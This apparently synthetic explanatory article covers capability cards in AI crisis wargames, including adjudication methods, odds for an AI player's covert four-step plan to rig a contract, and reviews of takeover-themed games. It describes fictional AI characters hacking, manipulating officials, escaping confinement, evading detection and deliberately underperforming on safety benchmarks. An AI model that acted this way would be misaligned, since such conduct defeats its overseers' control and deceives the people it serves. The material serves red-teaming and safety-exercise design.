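# Capability cards and umpire-granted powers for AI players in wargames

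## What capability cards are and how umpires enforce them

A capability card is a written statement, on a card or in a player's briefing, that the player has a certain ability. The umpire must honour it. These cards are useful when a character in a wargame can do something that its player cannot. This is the case in some crisis games about artificial intelligence, which include an AI player, meaning a person, a team or a language model that plays an advanced AI system. The character may be able to break into a ministry's network, win over a hostile official or copy itself onto rented servers. The player cannot do these things at the level the scenario calls for, so the rules or the umpire declare that the character can.

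### Wargames, seminar wargames and matrix games

Military organisations have no agreed definition of a wargame. NATO defines it as a simulation of a military operation that follows specific rules, data and procedures. In its *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), the UK Ministry of Defence prefers a working definition of a scenario-based model of warfare in which events and the players' decisions affect each other. A wargame need not involve fighting. Many deal with politics, economics or information, and their organisers often just call them games. The umpire, also called the adjudicator, facilitator, game master or white cell, decides what happens when a player acts.

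A seminar wargame is mainly moderated discussion, with few fixed rules. A small group, usually of experts, talks through a situation, makes decisions and then has to deal with the results. Selway (2025), in *Different Wargames for Different Purposes*, ranks it one step above a "bunch of guys sitting around talking" because the players make decisions and somebody adjudicates the consequences.

A matrix game gives the argument more structure. Players state an action and argue for and against its success, and then an umpire, a vote or dice decide whether it succeeds. The American designer Chris Engle published the method in 1992. According to the handbook of Wargame Developments, a society of wargame designers and players, he wanted a way to play an entire country, including its culture and beliefs. Engle thought earlier designs missed the point by trying to put a number on everything that mattered.

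### One turn of a matrix game

The same handbook gives an example turn in which a player commands an army in Spain. The player first states the action, a forced march to Madrid, and then the intended effect, that the troops arrive. The player may then give up to three reasons why this should work, and here gives three: the weather is fair, the troops have rested, and the commander knows the route.

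The other players may then object. If the month is February and the army has just fought a hard battle, the reasons about weather and rest are very weak. The umpire weighs the remaining reasons and sets a probability of success, and a dice roll decides the outcome. In some groups, the other players judge the argument instead of the umpire. A successful argument stays in force until a later one overturns it, so the army remains in Madrid until someone successfully argues that it leaves.

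Organisers usually keep the debate short. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Adjudication*, a background text for a 2020 course in Canberra, describes two ways to do this. Under "pros and cons", the proposer lists the points in favour and the other players summarise the points against. Under "three reasons", each player may offer only their three best reasons. The school classes the matrix game as a form of consensus because the players accept the umpire's odds before anyone rolls the dice.

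In a matrix game, an AI player can attempt almost anything without a card, provided the umpire or the players find it believable. Players may make arguments about the enemy's troops, disease, public opinion, or even a change to the combat rules.

### Free and rigid adjudication

Modern wargaming began in Prussia. Georg von Reisswitz showed a first design to a group of princes in 1811, and his son Georg completed the combat rules in 1824. That year the Chief of the Prussian General Staff saw the game, called Kriegsspiel ("wargame"), and introduced it to the army. The Australian Army's *Wargaming Handbook* (2022) describes how players wrote orders, the umpire moved blocks on a map accordingly, and dice determined the losses. This is rigid adjudication, in which fixed rules and tables determine the outcome.

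As the rules grew, umpires found them slow to apply. After 1870 a free version came into use, in which the umpire heard both sides' plans and ruled on them from experience and a sense of what was militarily likely. This is still what free adjudication means. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire follows the rules but may modify or overrule the result. Consensual adjudication is looser than free adjudication because players and umpires decide together. Most games mix these styles.

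Even a free umpire applies rules of a kind. In a talk summarised in *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022), Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication at the US Naval War College's wargaming department, argued that experts who give rulings apply unwritten rules drawn from their own careers. Those rules can rest on little experience. Pellegrino doubted that anyone could really tell him how to repel 20 bombers from the sea, because hardly anyone has had to do it.

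Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that the common adjudication methods become unreliable when a game deals with a novel problem, such as information warfare, for which experience and data are scarce. He thinks one main cause is the belief that adjudicators are impartial controllers, when they are in fact dominant players. A crisis involving a superhuman AI system is surely novel in this sense. It also falls largely within the areas that Mouat (2025), in *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, classes as "unmeasurable", which include politics, influence and cyber operations.

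A capability card amounts to rigid adjudication inside a game that may otherwise be free. The umpire gives up the right to overrule on the one point the card covers. The designer judges whether the ability is plausible, and does so before play begins. The Naval Postgraduate School observes that the strength numbers on ordinary wargame pieces likewise shift some of the need for good judgement from the umpire to the designer.

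### Why an AI role is a special difficulty

Those strength numbers are themselves a kind of grant. A cardboard counter for a brigade of the US 10th Mountain Division may carry the figures 5-4-3, for attack, defence and movement, and players accept that the brigade fights at that strength, though no real fighting takes place. An AI character differs from the brigade in two ways.

Designers can draw on weapons trials and past battles when they rate a brigade or a missile. They have no such record for an AI system that does not yet exist, so they must extrapolate from present systems or simply assume what it can do.

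The second difference is that an AI player has to choose moves for a character assumed to plan better than anyone in the room. A player who commands a brigade only has to reason like a general, which people can do, some of them well. Wargame Developments came across a milder form of this problem in role-playing games, where the rules give a character strengths and weaknesses that the player lacks. The handbook observes that a natural leader can act a coward with reasonable ease, but a shy and timid player cannot act a natural leader, so it recommends typecasting. Typecasting cannot work for a superhuman AI because no human player has its abilities.

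Having a current language model play the AI narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The model may write faster and know more than the human players, but in a scenario about a more advanced system, it still has to play something more capable than itself. The ministry in the game also has no real network, so even a model that is good at hacking can only declare that it hacks. It can actually persuade, however, because there are real people at the table.

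### Granted, argued and demonstrated power

An ability can take effect in a game in three ways. A granted power works by rule or by the umpire's decision. An argued power works if the player convinces the other players or the umpire that it would. A demonstrated power works only if the player actually performs it during the game. For example, suppose the AI player wants an energy ministry official to approve a contract for a data centre, whose computers the AI system plans to use for itself.

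An AI player with a granted power might hold a card that reads, "Once per turn, persuade one official to take a decision within that official's authority." To get a contract signed, the player shows the card to the umpire and names an official. The umpire checks that the official has the authority to approve the contract and that the player has not yet used the card this turn. If both are true, the official signs. The AI player does not have to write a persuasive argument, and nobody may object that the official would have known better. Other cards improve the odds of success instead of guaranteeing it.

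The human players may see very little of this. In a closed game, where players know only what their characters could know, the umpire might tell them that the ministry has approved a data centre without saying that the AI system had asked for it. Burns and colleagues report that adjudicators at the Naval War College similarly give players small pieces of the result, and that players often complain the adjudicators have got it wrong because they expected something different. An umpire with a card can at least respond to such complaints by pointing to a rule.

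The card establishes that an official gives way, but the umpire must still judge how far that power reaches and what it leads to. For example, the umpire decides whether it works on an official whose minister has told her to refuse, and whether an auditor will notice the contract next month. Two umpires with the same card could therefore run rather different games.

Under an argued power, the same request becomes a matrix-game turn. The AI player says the system approaches the official and she signs. The player might argue that the official is behind on an investment target, that the system has studied every speech she has given, and that the supplier will pay for the grid connection. The other players might reply that the law requires a second signature and that journalists are watching the ministry. The umpire then sets the odds, or the group votes.

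Here the people present decide by what seems plausible to them, which limits the character's ability to what they can believe. The AI player would get no credit for a method of persuasion that nobody in the room understands, even if a real system might one day use it. The human players also hear the whole plan, which a covert manipulator would have kept from them. The AI player can avoid this second problem by making the argument to the umpire in private, but the character's ability is still limited to what the umpire can believe.

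Under a demonstrated power, the AI player writes the letter or holds the conversation, and the participant who plays the official decides whether to sign, so no umpire has to rule on whether the appeal works. The participant sees the actual words, as do the other players if the exchange is open. Hobby wargamers have long built games on this principle. Wargame Developments describes six players who used a park bench as an eighteenth-century ship's gun, with elastic cords for powder and a tennis ball for shot. Their own skill determined whether they hit. Mouat advises more generally that players should do things rather than be told about them.

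A demonstration's weakness is that it measures the player's own ability. If the letter fails, the group learns that one person, in a few minutes, could not persuade a colleague who may well have known the request came from the AI role. This shows almost nothing about what a superhuman system could do. The method works much better in a game that tests a present-day model's own persuasiveness than in one about a future system.

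It also matters who plays the official. If the umpire does, a granted power overrides no participant's decision. If a participant does, the umpire must tell them that the official has agreed, whatever the participant thinks of the offer, and ask them to continue from there. The UK Ministry of Defence treats players' decisions as what drives a wargame, and a persuasion card takes one of those decisions away. A hacking card interferes less directly, because it changes a player's situation but lets the player choose how to respond.

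### Two questions about granted powers

If a card secures a contract for the AI player, and the contract supplies the computing power that wins the game, then the designer decided part of the result in advance. People who hear only that "the AI won" may mistake an assumption for a finding. The problem is less serious if the AI player also had to achieve a lot without a card.

The designers' imagination may limit the threats that a game can show. The Australian Army warns that players cannot properly explore novel tactics or technologies that a game's structure and rules do not enable. After the Second World War, Admiral Chester Nimitz said that the US Naval War College had played out the war with Japan so often that nothing in it came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks, which "we had not visualised".

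A card's wording may affect which AI capabilities a game can represent. A method card specifies how the AI system acts, for instance by exploiting a software flaw, so it covers only methods that the designer knew of. An effect card specifies only what the system achieves, such as access to the ministry's network, and leaves the means open. It therefore allows for methods that nobody has thought of yet, but also for feats that no real system could manage. If a card grants such a feat, the game overstates the threat, and an umpire who has to honour the card cannot correct the error during play.

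## How a granted power changes the odds of an AI player's plan

Besides choosing between a method card and an effect card, the designer of a capability card must also decide what the player gives up to use the power, how often the player may use it, who might notice, how the other players can defend against it, whether its use is secret, and how far the umpire may overrule it. In a game that uses dice, some of these choices change the AI player's chances severalfold.

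### What a card has to settle

Matrix games limit how many actions a player can take, so it matters whether using a card counts as one. Mouat (2020), in *Practical Advice on Matrix Games*, gives each player one action per turn, because part of the insight comes from seeing what a player puts first. If using the card counts as that action, the AI player must choose between hacking the ministry and lobbying it. If it doesn't, the AI player can in effect act twice. A designer may want that, since an AI system could presumably do many things at once. Mouat mentions letting a powerful player who faces many opponents argue twice in a turn, but he prefers to balance the roles, because extra arguments slow the game.

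A card also needs a limit on uses and a rule for detection. "Detected" could mean that the ministry notices a break-in, or that it knows the AI system was responsible, and the next turn will be very different in each case. In his later slides, Mouat lists an "unfortunate success" among the possible results of a roll, which would suit a break-in that works but leaves evidence.

The human players need counter-measures to do anything about the power. Mouat's guide describes a useful device called levels of protection. A secret base might have a hidden location, a fence and guards, and an intruder needs a successful argument to get past each. He advises against more than three levels, because the base would then dominate the game. A hacking card could remove one level or all of them, and the human players could use turns to add more.

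Secrecy is harder to handle. In Mouat's games, a player can write down an action and hand it to the facilitator, who keeps it hidden until events reveal it. Mouat reserves this for misdirection, such as swapping real blueprints for fakes before a burglary, and wants players to argue ordinary spying in the open. An AI player with a covert plan would break that rule nearly every turn. Secrecy also improves the plan's odds, because under Mouat's rules an action succeeds automatically if nobody challenges it. Players can't challenge an action they don't know about, so the umpire has to raise the objections for them.

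The designer can leave some questions to the umpire, such as whether a particular target is within reach, but the umpire should answer them before anyone rolls. The Naval Postgraduate School lists several problems with replaying a disputed result, including that players cannot forget what happened the first time. For technical questions, such as whether a type of hacking attack is possible, Mouat would consider asking a panel of experts. He would not ask them how people will respond to a conflict, because he thinks role-play predicts that better. He also calls it a common error to argue that another player's character agrees to something, since that player is in the room and can answer. A designer who follows him would restrict a persuasion card to officials nobody is playing.

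### Ability, access and permission

A card that says only "hacking" doesn't specify what the AI system has to work with. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes an AI system's capabilities from the circumstances that let it use them. Capabilities are what the system can do under ideal conditions. The deployment context is the system's intended use and the environment in which it operates. Affordances are its resources and opportunities for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or the means to send email. Permissions are the authorisations to use its capabilities through those affordances. For example, a system may have access to a social media site and read posts there without permission to publish any, and permission to publish would be useless without access to the site.

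Suppose the AI system's deployment context is an energy ministry, which uses it to summarise responses to public consultations. Staff upload the documents, and the system lacks the affordance of a connection to the ministry's internal network. It has permission to read the responses, but not to read or change the bids for a data centre contract. To rig the contract, the system must reach the internal network, break into it, obtain an administrator's rights and alter the scores of the bids.

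The AI player now plays a card that reads, "Hacking: gain access to any computer system." The designer may have meant only that the system is superhumanly good at breaking in, which is one of the four steps. An umpire in a hurry may take the card to cover the missing connection and the administrator's rights as well. The word "any" also makes the deployment context irrelevant, so a system that summarises documents can reach a power station as easily as its own ministry, even though nobody at the table decided to grant all these powers.

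Permission is harder to handle, because hacking means acting without it. A card cannot make the ministry authorise a change to the bids, but it can give the AI system a stolen account that is technically able to make the change. The designer should therefore specify what kind of account a break-in gives. A narrower card might read, "If you have a connection to a network, add 2 to your roll to break into it. You gain the rights of an ordinary user." The AI player then has to get the connection and the administrator's rights some other way, and the human players can try to stop it from doing so.

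These distinctions matter most in a game about policy. Stix and colleagues advise policymakers to limit affordances and permissions to what a task requires, partly because researchers do not agree on which capabilities would lead to a loss of control. Human players might apply this advice by cutting the AI system off from the network. If the umpire lets the hacking card work anyway, the players may conclude that such restrictions are useless, when they failed only because of how the card was worded. The designer might have a good reason to let the system through, since Stix and colleagues think much more advanced systems could plausibly get around restrictions or talk people into granting more access. But that is a separate assumption from skill at hacking, and it should have its own line on the card.

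### Bonus cards and probability cards

In most recreational matrix games, according to Mouat, players roll two six-sided dice and need a total of 7 or more. They add 1 for each good reason in favour and subtract 1 for each good reason against. Of the 36 possible rolls, 21 total at least 7, so an action with evenly balanced arguments succeeds 58.3% of the time. Mouat likes this slight tilt towards success because it moves the story along. When he wants exactly 50%, he rolls one red die and one green die and counts a total of 7 as a failure if the red die is higher.

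Mouat's "spendable bonus" cards are more modest than most capability cards, and players can earn them during the game. For example, a government that successfully argues for anti-corruption measures gains popular support that it can use later on a difficult roll. Each card applies to one area, such as diplomacy or information. Under a scheme Mouat credits to Professor Rex Brynen, one card adds or subtracts 1 on a relevant roll, two cards give the player an extra argument in that area during their own turn, and three give one at any point in the game.

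For an ordinary action, adding two cards to one roll helps about as much as using them for a second attempt. If the umpire lets a player add both cards to the roll, the chance of success rises from 58.3% to 83.3%. With a second attempt instead, the chance of succeeding at least once is 82.6%. Adding the cards is better for a hard action. When the player needs 10 or more, it raises the chance from 16.7% to 41.7%, while a second attempt raises it only to 30.6%.

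Mouat also describes cue cards, which draw attention to a capability or weakness, such as a gap in one side's weapons. All the players can see them, and a player still has to argue for the effect, so a cue card prompts an argued power.

Professional games usually replace the fixed target of 7 with a vote using estimative-probability cards. The Game Crafter's *MaGCK Deck 1*, a deck for matrix games, has the values 0%, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%. After hearing the arguments, each participant chooses a card without discussion, and everyone reveals their choice at the same time. The facilitator takes the most common or the middle value and rolls percentage dice against it.

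Capability cards fit this method less neatly. Mouat suggests that a bonus card might add about 10 percentage points to the chance of success, but he warns that this differs from adding 1 to a roll of two dice. When a player needs 7 or more, +1 raises the chance of success by 13.9 points and +2 raises it by 25. When the player needs 11 or more, +1 raises it by only 8.3.

The voters may also have allowed for the card already, so an umpire who adds 10 points could count it twice. Jones (2025), in *Expressing Uncertainty*, points out that the odds players assign depend on how well they express or hide their own uncertainty, and few players can be certain about a superhuman AI. The gaps in the deck magnify small differences of opinion. If most people vote 50% on each of four steps, the whole plan succeeds 6.3% of the time, compared with 24.0% if they vote 70%.

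### The odds of a four-step plan

Suppose that, in the AI system's plan to rig the data centre contract, the AI player needs 7 or more on each of the four steps, gets one attempt at each, and fails if any step fails. The chance of passing each step is 58.3%. If the steps are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another, the chance of passing all four is 58.3% to the fourth power, or 11.6%. The table shows how different cards change this.

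| Card | Chance that all four steps succeed |
|---|---|
| No card | 11.6% |
| +2 on one step | 16.5% |
| Up to three attempts at one step | 18.4% |
| Automatic success on one step | 19.8% |
| +1 on every step | 27.2% |
| Automatic success on two steps | 34.0% |
| +2 on every step | 48.2% |
| Automatic success on three steps | 58.3% |
| Up to three attempts at every step | 74.1% |

A card that adds 2 to the roll at every step of this four-step plan makes it more than twice as likely to succeed as a card that guarantees success on one step. The guarantee multiplies the plan's chance of success by 1.71, while the +2 multiplies it by 1.43 at each step, or about 4.2 over all four.

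Automatic success on one step becomes more useful than a +2 on every step if that step is much harder than the others. Suppose that breaking into the network requires a roll of 11 or more, which Mouat treats as roughly a 10% chance. Without a card, the plan succeeds only 1.7% of the time. A +2 on every step raises this to 16.1%, while automatic success on the break-in raises it to 19.8%. Designers are likely to write cards for such steps because they seem to need a superhuman AI.

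Automatic success on one of four steps has the same effect on the odds as deleting that step from the plan. If the umpire takes the loosely worded hacking card to cover only the break-in, the plan succeeds 19.8% of the time. If the umpire also lets the card supply the connection and the administrator's rights, the AI player has only one roll left to make, and the chance of success is 58.3%. Effect cards are particularly prone to this ambiguity because an effect such as "gain access" may take several steps to achieve.

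The designer also influences the odds by deciding how many steps a plan needs. Mouat recommends that even a big project should take no more than three successful arguments. Under his rules, unchallenged actions succeed automatically, which shortens plans further. The 11.6% therefore applies only if somebody raises a serious objection at every step.

### Repeated attempts and the risk of detection

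A card is much stronger if the AI player can try it on three turns instead of one. At 58.3% per attempt, the chance of at least one success rises to 92.8%, because all three attempts fail only 7.2% of the time. Steve Jackson Games makes a similar point about the board wargames *Ogre* and *G.E.V.*, where two attacks at 1-1 odds are better than one at 2-1.

Some rules forbid retrying a failed action. In a short form of the matrix-game rules in the *History of Wargaming Project*, an action that fails "cannot happen in the game". A card that reads "once per turn" overrides this rule, perhaps without the designer noticing, by letting the player try again on the next turn.

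Repeated use should also carry more risk. If each use has a one-in-six chance of detection, three uses all go undetected 57.9% of the time. A sensible player would stop after the first success. If the umpire rolls a separate die for detection, that player breaks in undetected within three attempts 71.4% of the time.

The designer can instead use the same dice for both results. A total of 4 or less also comes up one time in six. If those totals count as detection, only failed attempts can expose the AI system, and the player breaks in unseen 76.6% of the time. The card should also explain what detection does, because discovery might only embarrass the AI company, or it might lead the ministry to shut the system down.

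### When the steps are not independent

The steps of a real plan are often not independent, because they depend on the same things. Suppose the ministry's security is poor in half of all games and good in the other half. Each step succeeds 83.3% of the time against poor security and 33.3% against good security. A single step still succeeds 58.3% of the time on average, but the four-step plan succeeds 24.7% of the time, compared with 11.6% if the steps were independent. When security is poor, it is poor at every step, so the successes tend to occur together.

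The same link makes repeated attempts less valuable. The chance that at least one of three attempts at a step succeeds falls from 92.8% to 85.0%, because a player who has failed once is probably facing good security. In the extreme case, every attempt depends on a single software flaw. If the flaw exists 58.3% of the time and always works when it does, the full plan succeeds 58.3% of the time, and so does any one step, no matter how many times the player tries it.

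The umpire can create such links too. Mouat recommends an automatic bonus for actions that build on earlier successes. If this bonus is +1 on every step after the first, the plan succeeds 22.0% of the time without any card. That is a better chance than an automatic success on one step would give if the steps were independent. An umpire might also subtract 1 after each failed attempt because the ministry's staff are now more alert. At least one of three attempts would then succeed 82.4% of the time.

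### Which drafting choices matter most

The right to retry a failed step takes the fewest words to grant and has the largest effect. Mouat recommends at least six turns, so that players have to live with their earlier decisions. An AI player that may retry a failed step on the next turn completes all four steps within six turns 51.0% of the time without a bonus, slightly more often than one with +2 on every step but no retries. With both retries and the +2 bonus, the plan succeeds 93.8% of the time.

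The number of steps that a card covers matters almost as much, and it is easier to get wrong. Players can see a +2 and object to it, but they may never notice that the umpire has skipped two rolls because the word "hacking" seemed to include them. The size of a bonus matters less, unless the bonus applies throughout the plan or to a step that would otherwise almost certainly fail.

A strict detection rule is the most effective restraint. For the AI player with +2 on every step and six turns to finish, cutting the bonus to +1 lowers the chance of success from 93.8% to 78.4%. Keeping the +2 but adding a one-in-six chance on each use that detection ends the plan lowers the chance of success to 40.7%. A designer who wants a powerful AI player that the humans can still stop should therefore focus more on detection than on the size of the bonus.

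## What written rules give the AI player

Written rules for AI roles range from a full rulebook to almost nothing. In The Treacherous Turn, a tabletop role-playing game, all the players control one AI system, which has specialised abilities set out in the rules. In The Endgame, about 40 people played companies, governments and an AI faction, with hardly any rules about what each could do. The REAIM war game, written for a summit on military AI, has printed capability cards, but they are for human factions.

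Rules and design documents show what a designer meant a player to have, but not how generously an umpire reads them or whether players ever use a given ability. Designers also change their minds. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) discusses Intelligence Rising, a game about competition between AI developers that began as a free-form game and later acquired structured rules.

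### An AI built from specialisations

The Treacherous Turn is named after the idea that an AI system might behave well while it is weak and turn on people once it is strong. A small independent team developed the game from a project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers. The project's mentor was Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project. In *The Treacherous Turn is finished! (AI-takeover-themed tabletop RPG)* (2023), he recommended the game as a way to "red team" AI safety by thinking like a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. The players scheme together as the AI, and a game master plays all the humans who oppose them.

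The AI's abilities come in specialised "theories", such as digital theory and physical theory. Each has its own upgrades and insights, which the players record in an online companion described in The Treacherous Turn's *Web Tool*. Typically each player looks after one theory. No human can plan like a superhuman AI, but this division of labour helps a little, because the players pool their ideas and can spend ten minutes discussing a choice that the AI would make in a second.

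To use their abilities, the players work out a plan and enter it in a shared log, along with any game mechanics that apply. Once the AI has acted, they mark the entry as done. In the game's "long mode", the players also spend compute points, which stand for the AI's computing power, on computational actions. The tool tracks how many points each action uses, when it finishes and how much time passes in the game world. It also rolls dice for the game master and keeps track of events in the background.

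A compute budget would be useful on a capability card because it limits how often the AI player can retry. Suppose the AI player in the data centre example uses one point for each attempt at a step, and needs 7 or more on two dice each time. Six points give the four-step plan a 51.0% chance of success, the same as six turns with retries. Eight points raise this to 79.9%. If the human players find one of the AI's servers and cut the AI's budget from six points to five, the chance falls to 30.9%. The humans can therefore weaken the AI without knowing its plan, which is hard to do against a card whose only limit is "once per turn".

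### How a missing power shapes play

The Treacherous Turn's *Downloads* (2023) offers the core rules in four chapters and a short starter scenario, *A Game Called Reality*. The players act as an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human-like abilities or better) built to play games. Its job is to score as high as it can in an unfamiliar game that awards points for expressions of human happiness. It starts in a stage called "Confinement". In the version the team tested with players, the AI worked in a nursing home, could see what looked like a large game world outside, and tried to reach the internet to learn more about it.

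The AI in this scenario specialises in physical, agentic and epistemic theory. It lacks digital theory, although digital obstacles are prominent, so players who expect it to hack its way out need another plan. They might look for a carer they could persuade to connect the AI to the home's wireless network, or watch a visitor type a password. Both plans depend on people, whom the game master plays, and a carer may mention an odd request to her manager. A strong hacking power might have let the players avoid involving her.

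Leaving out a power can therefore be as informative as granting one. If players who cannot hack still find several believable routes to the internet, protecting the network alone would not have contained this AI. If every plan they propose eventually needs a break-in, the threat depends on hacking. A designer could run the scenario again with digital theory but without agentic theory to see which loss limits the AI more. A generic "superhuman AI" card does not allow this comparison because it grants every power at once.

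The AI's success in this scenario is still poor evidence that a real system would escape. The designers wrote it for beginners, made progress easy and rewarded players who "take risks and attempt outlandish plans". The game master also plays the opposition, so one person decides how alert the humans facing the AI are. A member of the team said they had designed the game almost entirely to be fun, with some thought for realism.

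For more serious use, Kokotajlo suggests writing new scenarios. Someone with a view about the most plausible path to AGI, the safety strategy companies will adopt and the likely regulations can build a scenario from all three and let a group attack it. The AI's specialisations then become another assumption in the scenario, and a careful author would explain why the system has them.

### Powers by declaration

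The AI entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix took the opposite approach in The Endgame, which he previewed in Berkeley, California. Over three rounds, teams of three played roles such as OpenAI, the US government, "Capital", "The Public" and "The AI", and a game master decided the results. A game designer who took part described the event in *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, which proposes a successor. A megagame is a game for dozens of players, usually organised in teams.

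The Endgame had no resources to spend and no list of permitted actions. OpenAI's players could release a new model by declaring that they had done so, and China's players could declare a cyberattack on the United States in the same way. Only the players' imagination, their characters' motives and the game master's discretion limited what they could do. The AI faction therefore needed no capability card, but the rules gave it no particular advantage, because every other team could declare actions just as freely.

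Some players were unsure whether the AI faction was a sentient superintelligence or a group of people misusing powerful AI models whose safeguards they had broken. The difference matters when the game master rules on a declared attack. Criminals have to sleep, and the police can arrest them, while a superintelligence might copy itself to another data centre before anyone notices. If the game master and the human teams imagine different attackers, they'll disagree about which defences should work.

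The designer found it hard to guess what the game master would allow, such as whether a team could build chip factories in the Texas desert and whether it could do something else in the same turn. Phoenix trusted players not to claim absurd powers. Another participant, who had also played the AI Futures Project's much longer exercise, thought the need for quick rulings limited how well both games could respond to creative strategies. The Endgame took about an hour and a half. If 13 teams each declared one action per round, the game master had just over two minutes for each action, even if the players spent no time talking.

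These loose rules had advantages. Phoenix needed a game people could learn very quickly, and the rules let players try things a designer might have left off a list. The three people who played The Public spent two rounds grumbling and then launched a coup against the US government, but the game ended without a decision on whether the coup had succeeded. An open set of actions lets players raise an unexpected threat, but the game master still needs time and some basis for deciding the outcome.

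### Unlocking abilities by tier

In the successor game, the designer would limit the human teams with five resources: chip fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. The AI players would follow different rules. The game might begin in early 2027, when the designer thinks an autonomous superintelligence is unlikely to be running yet, so the AI players would start as little more than spectators. Each new model would earn money for the company that built it but might turn out to be dangerous. As better models came into use, the AI players would unlock new abilities, perhaps including cyberattacks, persuasion, control of money and computing power, and eventually control of military units.

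By "Tier 6" (a provisional name), the AI would be almost unstoppable, perhaps even if the whole world dropped everything to fight it. Its current abilities would probably be secret. The designer argues that an even contest from the first turn would be boring and unrealistic, because people fear a hostile superintelligence precisely for its ability to creep up on them.

Under this scheme, the human players give the AI its powers by racing to build better models. The game could therefore test whether people who stand to profit will hold back, but not whether humanity can defeat a Tier 6 system, because the designer has largely decided that in advance.

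The proposal doesn't say how quickly the AI moves up the tiers, and the game's result could depend on this more than on anything the AI players do. Suppose the AI starts with no tier and five companies each release one model per round. If every release adds a tier, the AI reaches Tier 6 with the first release of the second round. If it gains only one tier per round, however many models come out, it ends a three-round game at Tier 3. If one company pauses, the AI advances a little more slowly under the first rule but just as fast under the second, because the other companies' releases still raise the tier each round.

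Secrecy makes it harder for the human players to learn from such decisions. If they agree to a pause and never find out which tier the AI had reached, they can't tell whether they acted in time. The designer suggests that AI safety non-profits could be a faction run by the game masters, "setting benchmarks and such". It could publish test results that hint at the AI's tier without revealing it, though a cunning AI player might try to do badly on them.

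Persuasion is the most awkward ability on the list, because participants in a megagame play nearly all the characters worth persuading. If the game master limited the power to minor characters, it would be worth little, so the AI players might have to do the persuading themselves.

One reader of the proposal suggested having a crowd of online viewers play the AI together, so that it could do far more at once than the human teams. The players would then demonstrate some of the AI's power that the rules would otherwise have to grant, because hundreds of people can watch every team's conversations and compare notes faster than three people can. They would still need a rule for deciding whether a cyberattack works. The designer also considered giving each faction its own victory conditions and having everyone else lose if the AI met its conditions. Human teams would then have a reason to contain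 the AI while still trying to undercut one another.

### Capability cards for human factions

*REAIM War Game*, by De Nooijer and Stolk, sets out a game for students in which the AI systems are tools. They developed it on behalf of the Dutch foreign and defence ministries for a summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain. The players form eight factions: two rival states, two companies, a group of non-governmental organisations, a drug cartel, an insurgent movement and a hacker collective. The game has 26 AI capabilities, each with three levels, and the cards describe what the AI can do at each level.

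At level I of the cyber attack card, the AI runs a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that can overwhelm a website with traffic. At level II, the AI imitates legitimate code or screens to get into a particular user's system. Level III is a virus that keeps rewriting itself to defeat countermeasures. This is a method card because every level specifies how the attack works.

The misinformation and disinformation card progresses from starting trending topics to running whole campaigns that influence the news. At level II, the AI poses as a human, keeps up relationships with individual people and feeds them personalised falsehoods. The top level of the cryptanalysis (codebreaking) card is closer to an effect card. It grants access to "any and all information" that a certain type of encryption does not protect. The cards also include a defence, since a faction with the level III cryptography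 card has that encryption.

States and companies can pay for research to gain a new capability or raise the level of one they have. Other factions have to trade for new capabilities or steal them. Research has a 40% to 80% chance of success, and the chance rises if other factions already have the capability or if two factions work together. Level II becomes available in the second turn and level III in the third and last. A faction that starts with cyber attack I and runs one project per turn therefore has a 16% to 64% chance of getting the self-adapting virus. It can then use the virus in at most two cyberspace orders before the game ends.

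Outside cyberspace, a faction assigns its capabilities to units such as ships or vehicles by writing codes on the backs of their cards. The other factions see each unit's type and owner, but the codes stay hidden until the owner turns the card over to use them. The teams then argue over the order as in a matrix game, and the owner rolls a ten-sided die against the chance the facilitator sets. An order goes badly wrong on 5% of rolls, and the facilitator may decide that the AI itself has made a fatal error.

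A REAIM card gives the faction the technology, so nobody may object that such a virus could not exist. Whether the virus shuts down a harbour is still open to argument.

Printed descriptions also go out of date. The language card lists "GPT 5" at level II, so no faction can develop it before the second turn, and describes it as weak in common sense, explanation and creativity. OpenAI has since released a real GPT-5. A facilitator using the cards today would have to choose between the printed text and what players know about that model.

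### What would change if an AI held the cards

The hacker collective is close to an AI player. It has no units or income, and it acts only in cyberspace. It starts with 22 of the 26 capabilities at level I, lacking only the four that deal with weapons and military command. A designer could recast it as an AI system with few rule changes, but several of the rules would then have odd effects.

The most important issue is who decides how much autonomy the AI has. De Nooijer and Stolk assume that the AI on every card can do its task without supervision, and they let the faction decide how much autonomy to allow. Keeping a human in charge may make the AI slower or less effective. If an AI player held the cards itself, nobody would be left to make this choice. A designer who wanted to preserve the choice could leave the cards with the human factions and let the AI player use any capability whose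 owner has granted it full autonomy. A faction that granted full autonomy to get a faster response would then also be letting the AI player use that capability.

Several rules would make the AI weaker than its cards suggest. At the end of each turn, the facilitators remove every offensive and defensive measure from the cyberspace board. An AI that had broken into a power company would have to break in again next turn, and it could not leave copies of itself behind. Misinformation can lower a country's stability, but if nothing else happens in the next turn, stability moves halfway back towards its normal level. A group of people can carry one capability and a ship can carry four. These limits make sense for equipment, but they would not stop software from running on rented servers.

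Other rules would make the AI player stronger. A faction that gains access to a capability keeps it for the rest of the game, so the human players could never retrain the AI or take an ability away from it. Cyberspace orders are anonymous unless something goes wrong or a defence exposes the sender, so the other teams might spend all three turns blaming each other for the AI's attacks. That could be the most instructive part of the game or just confusing.

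The hackers also start with a capability called "AI development", which the designers' overview of the cards doesn't describe. For human players, it is presumably a set of tools for building better systems. An AI player would want to use it to improve itself, but the rules bar the hackers from research. The designer would have to decide whether the AI can do research, what resources that would take, and whether success raises one capability or all of them. If it raises them all, the ordinary research rules would do little to limit the AI.

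### Who sets the power and who can check it

The table compares the three games and the proposed successor to The Endgame.

| | The Treacherous Turn | The Endgame | Proposed successor | REAIM war game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the power? | Rulebook and scenario author | The team that declares it, subject to the game master | Designer's tiers, unlocked by AI progress | Printed cards, with odds set by the facilitator |
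| What limits it? | Specialisations, compute points and the game master | The game master's discretion | The current tier | Level, space on units and a die roll |
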